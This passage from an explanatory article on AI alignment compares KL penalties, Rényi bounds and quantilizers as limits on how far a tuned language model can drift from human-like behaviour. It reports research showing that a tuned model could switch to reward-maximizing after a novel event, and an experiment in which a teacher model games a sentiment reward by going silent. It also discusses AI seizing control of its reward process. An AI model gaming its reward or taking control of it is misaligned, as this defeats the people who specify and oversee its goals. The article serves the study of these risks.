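Other limits lie between this one and the KL penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes replacing KL with a Rényi divergence, a related measure that gives more weight to large increases in probability. With a Rényi divergence of order 2, an act's new probability can't exceed the square root of p × exp(budget). For an act that starts at one in a billion, the limits compare as follows:

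| Limit on the tuned model | Highest probability the act can reach |
|---|---|
| KL divergence of 20 nats | 97% |
| KL divergence of 10 nats | 52% |
| KL divergence of 1 nat | 6% |
| Rényi divergence (order 2) of 1 nat | 1 in 19,000 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 1 in 10 million |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 1 in 100 million |

Developers can get a similar limit without any new training. In Kang and colleagues' arrangement, a base model writes several replies and a tuned model picks one. With ten candidates, no reply can be more than ten times as likely as it is under the base model alone.

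But the limit weakens quickly over a series of decisions. If a quantilizer with a q of 0.1 makes nine choices in a row, a particular sequence can become a billion times as likely, so the guarantee no longer rules out a one-in-a-billion catastrophe. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. A designer could apply the limit once to a whole plan, but would need a good model of which such plans people carry out.

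*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee also depends on how the stated reward can be wrong. The guarantee holds if the reward leaves out harms but can't leave out unlimited benefits. If the reward can be wrong by any amount in either direction, only pure imitation has a guarantee, because a quantilizer might discard the actions whose unstated benefits made the demonstrations good on average.

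Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, but the real aim was to travel forward without falling. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to lean until it fell over. Quantilizers did better than reinforcement learning in all three tasks, but they clearly beat imitation only with the hopping robot, at a q of 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation at pinball, the one task where the guarantee applied. These quantilizers were neural networks trained on a few hundred to a few thousand demonstrations, so they only approximated theoretical quantilizers. The experiments support using quantilizers instead of unrestricted optimization, but they are weak evidence that a quantilizer can be much more capable than an imitator.

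### When the imitator is uncertain

Even a strict limit keeps the tuned model close to the imitator, not to people. An imitator may give a tiny probability to an act that people never commit, because its training data is too limited to rule the act out and next-token training hardly penalizes the error. A tuned model that copied the imitator exactly would incur no penalty, yet KL(tuned model ‖ people) would be infinite because people never commit that act. Training on rewards could then make the act much more common.

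In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues prove that even an ideally careful imitator has this problem. Like the predictor in Christiano's objection, their imitator considers every possible program and favours shorter ones. For any program that describes people well, there is a longer one that makes the same predictions until a certain event happens for the first time, then starts maximizing reward. Past data can't distinguish the two, so the imitator gives the altered program less weight only because it is longer.

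If the instruction took 20 bits, the altered programs would keep about a millionth of the total weight. A tuned model could then switch to maximizing reward after the event and incur a one-time penalty of at most 14 nats, no matter how long it continued.

Twenty bits is probably far too few, because the instruction has to describe the reward, the event and a method of searching for plans. At 1,000 bits, the upper bound on the divergence would be about 700 nats, far more than a tight limit would allow for one answer. But the theorem covers the agent's whole lifetime, and an agent allowed to diverge by 10 nats in each answer could reach 700 nats after 70 answers.

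More training data hardly helps. As the imitator sees more of the world, the simplest event it has never seen becomes more complicated, which makes the instruction longer. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the instruction's length grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They compare the problem to self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

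The theorem shows that a model could maximize reward with a small KL penalty, but not that doing so would be catastrophic. Cohen and colleagues think it could be, because a sufficiently capable agent might get the most reward by taking control of the process that assigns it. A designer who was sure that getting the highest reward required nothing harmful would have less reason to worry about the result.

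### A teacher who says nothing

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained a model to play a teacher talking to a student. Mixtral, a base model, played the student and also served as the frozen copy. The teacher earned a reward between 0 and 1 for each student reply, depending on how positive a separate program judged it to be. They found that an ordinary KL penalty was either too weak to restrain the model once it had found a good strategy, or so strong that the model never learned. They instead built the model so that its total divergence over a 256-token conversation couldn't exceed a fixed budget.

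With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty replies. The student then did the same, and its empty replies counted as neutral, which earned 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more empty replies. It used much of its budget in the first few turns, because once a conversation has fallen silent, Mixtral itself is likely to continue the silence. With a budget of 10 nats, the teacher was silent less consistently. When GPT-3.5 compared conversations, it judged the original Mixtral teacher better than the 10-nat teacher 85 percent of the time and better than the 20-nat teacher 89 percent of the time.

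Longer conversations with the same total budget had at least as large a share of empty replies, even though their divergence per token was lower. Developers who watch only the average divergence per token could therefore miss a lasting change in behaviour.

A model tuned with a budget of 10 nats can always follow a strategy only if the starting model follows it in at least one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 human conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence, and conclude that the tuned model is probably further from people than from Mixtral. Their conclusion is plausible, but they didn't count such conversations, and the teacher model tuned with 10 nats wasn't always silent.

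The experiment is good evidence that a tuned model can exploit an imitator's tendency to give some simple behaviour too much probability, but much weaker evidence about catastrophe. A silent teacher is unhelpful but harmless, and silence raised the reward because of how the sentiment program scored empty text. In the abstract, published in July 2025, Cohen and colleagues write that "systems today are too weak to exhibit this theorized failure precisely". Today's models are far more capable than Mixtral, so the experiment would be worth repeating.

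### "Don't do anything I mightn't do"

Cohen and colleagues propose to keep the KL limit but change the imitator, replacing the principle "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". They would use the imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, which asks for help when it is unsure. If one of its leading hypotheses is true, this imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would, so a tuned model within 10 nats of the imitator is also within 10 nats of the demonstrator.

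This solves the problem of the imitator's uncertainty, but a KL limit is still loose. If the demonstrator has a one-in-a-billion chance of doing something terrible, a model within 10 nats of the demonstrator could do it half the time. The proposal rules out only acts the demonstrator would never take. Combining the cautious imitator with a quantilizer would give a stronger guarantee for acts the demonstrator would take very rarely.

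No one knows how to build the cautious imitator efficiently. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on a group of models as a substitute where mistakes could be catastrophic. They also expect the method to limit how far an AI can surpass people.

In an online discussion of the paper, one commenter argued that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what they couldn't do themselves. Another replied that rewards don't always extend to new situations either, and that someone who can extrapolate from past rewards can probably also extrapolate from past examples of normal behaviour. Someone also suggested checking that the model's behaviour looks normal in a high-level summary as well as token by token. In the teacher experiment, the summary would be that the teacher said nothing, which would be easy to spot. Nobody in the discussion had tested this, and a subtler departure from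 normal behaviour might still have an ordinary summary.

### The case that tuning keeps human restraint

Preference training might remove the worst of human behaviour while keeping most human restraint. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that the RLHF objective is equivalent to approximating a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. On this view, tuning selects from what the starting model might already do. This fits the persona account, in which post-training selects a helpful character from the many the model learned to simulate. If that character resembles a conscientious person, it may share such a person's reluctance to seize power.

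An imitator of the general public would also reproduce human malice. Suppose one person in 1,000 would abuse a certain position of trust. A perfect imitator in that position would abuse it once in 1,000 times, and a company might run millions of copies. The exponential that can make rare acts common can also make this abuse much rarer. If the abuse earned 1 less in reward than everything else, tuning at a beta of 0.1 would reduce its rate to about one in 22 million.

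Training also can't directly reinforce an act that the model never produces during training. If a model produces ten million answers during training, a one-in-a-billion act has only a 1 percent chance of appearing among them. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds, in a simplified mathematical model, that reinforcement learning without a KL penalty concentrates on the valid strategies that the starting model already favoured most, which makes behaviour narrower but not stranger.

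These are good reasons to expect tuned assistants to behave better than the average web user in ordinary situations, but they are less reassuring about extreme ones. Labellers can penalize abuse only if they recognize it, and some harmful answers look helpful. Training can also make a model more likely to do something it never did during training. For example, models trained to write insecure code began to express a desire to harm people. Finally, whether a strategy counts as valid depends on the reward, and the silent teacher's strategy earned it.

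### Common behaviour and rare acts

The evidence that tuning makes models less human-like comes from things people do often, such as choosing between gambles, answering surveys and haggling, but the safety argument is about acts that almost no one commits. The average Cohen's d of 0.11 for instruction tuning on Psych-201 is therefore almost no evidence either way about the risk of catastrophe.

More data of the same kind wouldn't help much. Psych-201 contains 25.9 million responses, but hardly any of its experiments give participants an opportunity to do serious harm. Even if every response had been an opportunity for catastrophe and a model had chosen harmlessly each time, this would rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only catastrophe rates above about one in nine million decisions.

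Researchers have started to measure rarer behaviour. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) finds that models which seem safe when they answer each request once often give at least one harmful answer when sampled repeatedly. To estimate very small probabilities without billions of samples, it draws answers from a second, less safe model m and calculates

P(harm) = average over answers y from m of [harm(y) × π(y)/m(y)]

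where π is the tested model and harm(y) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. If the unsafe model gives a certain harmful answer 10 percent of the time and the tested model gives it once in ten billion times, each appearance of the answer counts as only a billionth. The method can miss any harm that the unsafe model doesn't produce, or that the program judging the answers doesn't recognize.

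*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures how likely a model is to misbehave on each of a limited set of requests, then predicts the worst case among the much larger number it will receive in use. In a small test with Claude 3.5 Haiku on requests for dangerous instructions, the method correctly predicted 75 percent of the time whether the model would be more likely than not to misbehave on the worst request.

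Both methods measure how often a model does harm, but the safety argument still lacks a measure of how much more often a tuned model does harm than an imitator or a person would. Researchers could put a base model and the versions tuned from it in the same simulated jobs, where each could do something extreme, such as taking over an employer's accounts. They could then use the sampling method above to estimate how likely each version is to do so. If tuning made no extreme act more than ten times as likely, the model would be behaving much like a quantilizer with a q of 0.1, at least in those situations. If it made some a million times as likely while the average divergence stayed small, the KL penalty would be the wrong safeguard.

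The comparison with people would be harder, because one-in-a-billion human acts are too rare to observe in any experiment. Researchers could compare models with people on less extreme, recorded misconduct, such as embezzlement, and see whether the gap grows as the acts get rarer. They would still have to extrapolate to catastrophe, but from much more relevant evidence than choices between gambles.

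### What a safety plan can still take from imitation

A developer who wants to rely on Cohen and Hutter's argument can train a model only to imitate people, without rewards. This preserves the argument's premise but gives up some ability. Hubinger and colleagues see no reason to expect such a model to surpass the people it imitates, so they prefer to have a model predict people it has never seen. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that imitators could still become superhuman by using tools, searching through far more options than a person can, or copying themselves, though there would again be no human behaviour to compare them with.

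Another option is to allow some training on rewards but limit how far the model departs from the imitator. This works well only if catastrophe is much rarer among human actions than the success the developer wants. If one human attempt in 100 would succeed at a task, a quantilizer with a q of 0.01 could succeed nearly every time, and the chance of a one-in-a-billion catastrophe would rise to at most one in ten million. If only one attempt in 100 million would succeed, making the quantilizer as reliable could raise the chance of that catastrophe to one in ten. A commenter on the forum post *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* considers quantilization safe when it amounts to imitating a slightly "lucky" human. It is therefore better suited to tasks that skilled people sometimes manage than to discoveries far beyond anyone's reach.

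The remaining option is to stop treating resemblance to people as the reason a model is safe. For assistants trained with a weak KL penalty or none, this is the most defensible choice today, because nobody has shown that they still behave like people in rare and extreme cases. Developers would then need direct evidence that the tuned model is safe, and other ways to correct its goals. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) suggests that an AI could keep learning what people want while it works, instead of maximizing a reward that its designers fixed in advance. Such an AI could recover from many mistakes in its original reward, but only if people noticed them before it did something irreversible.
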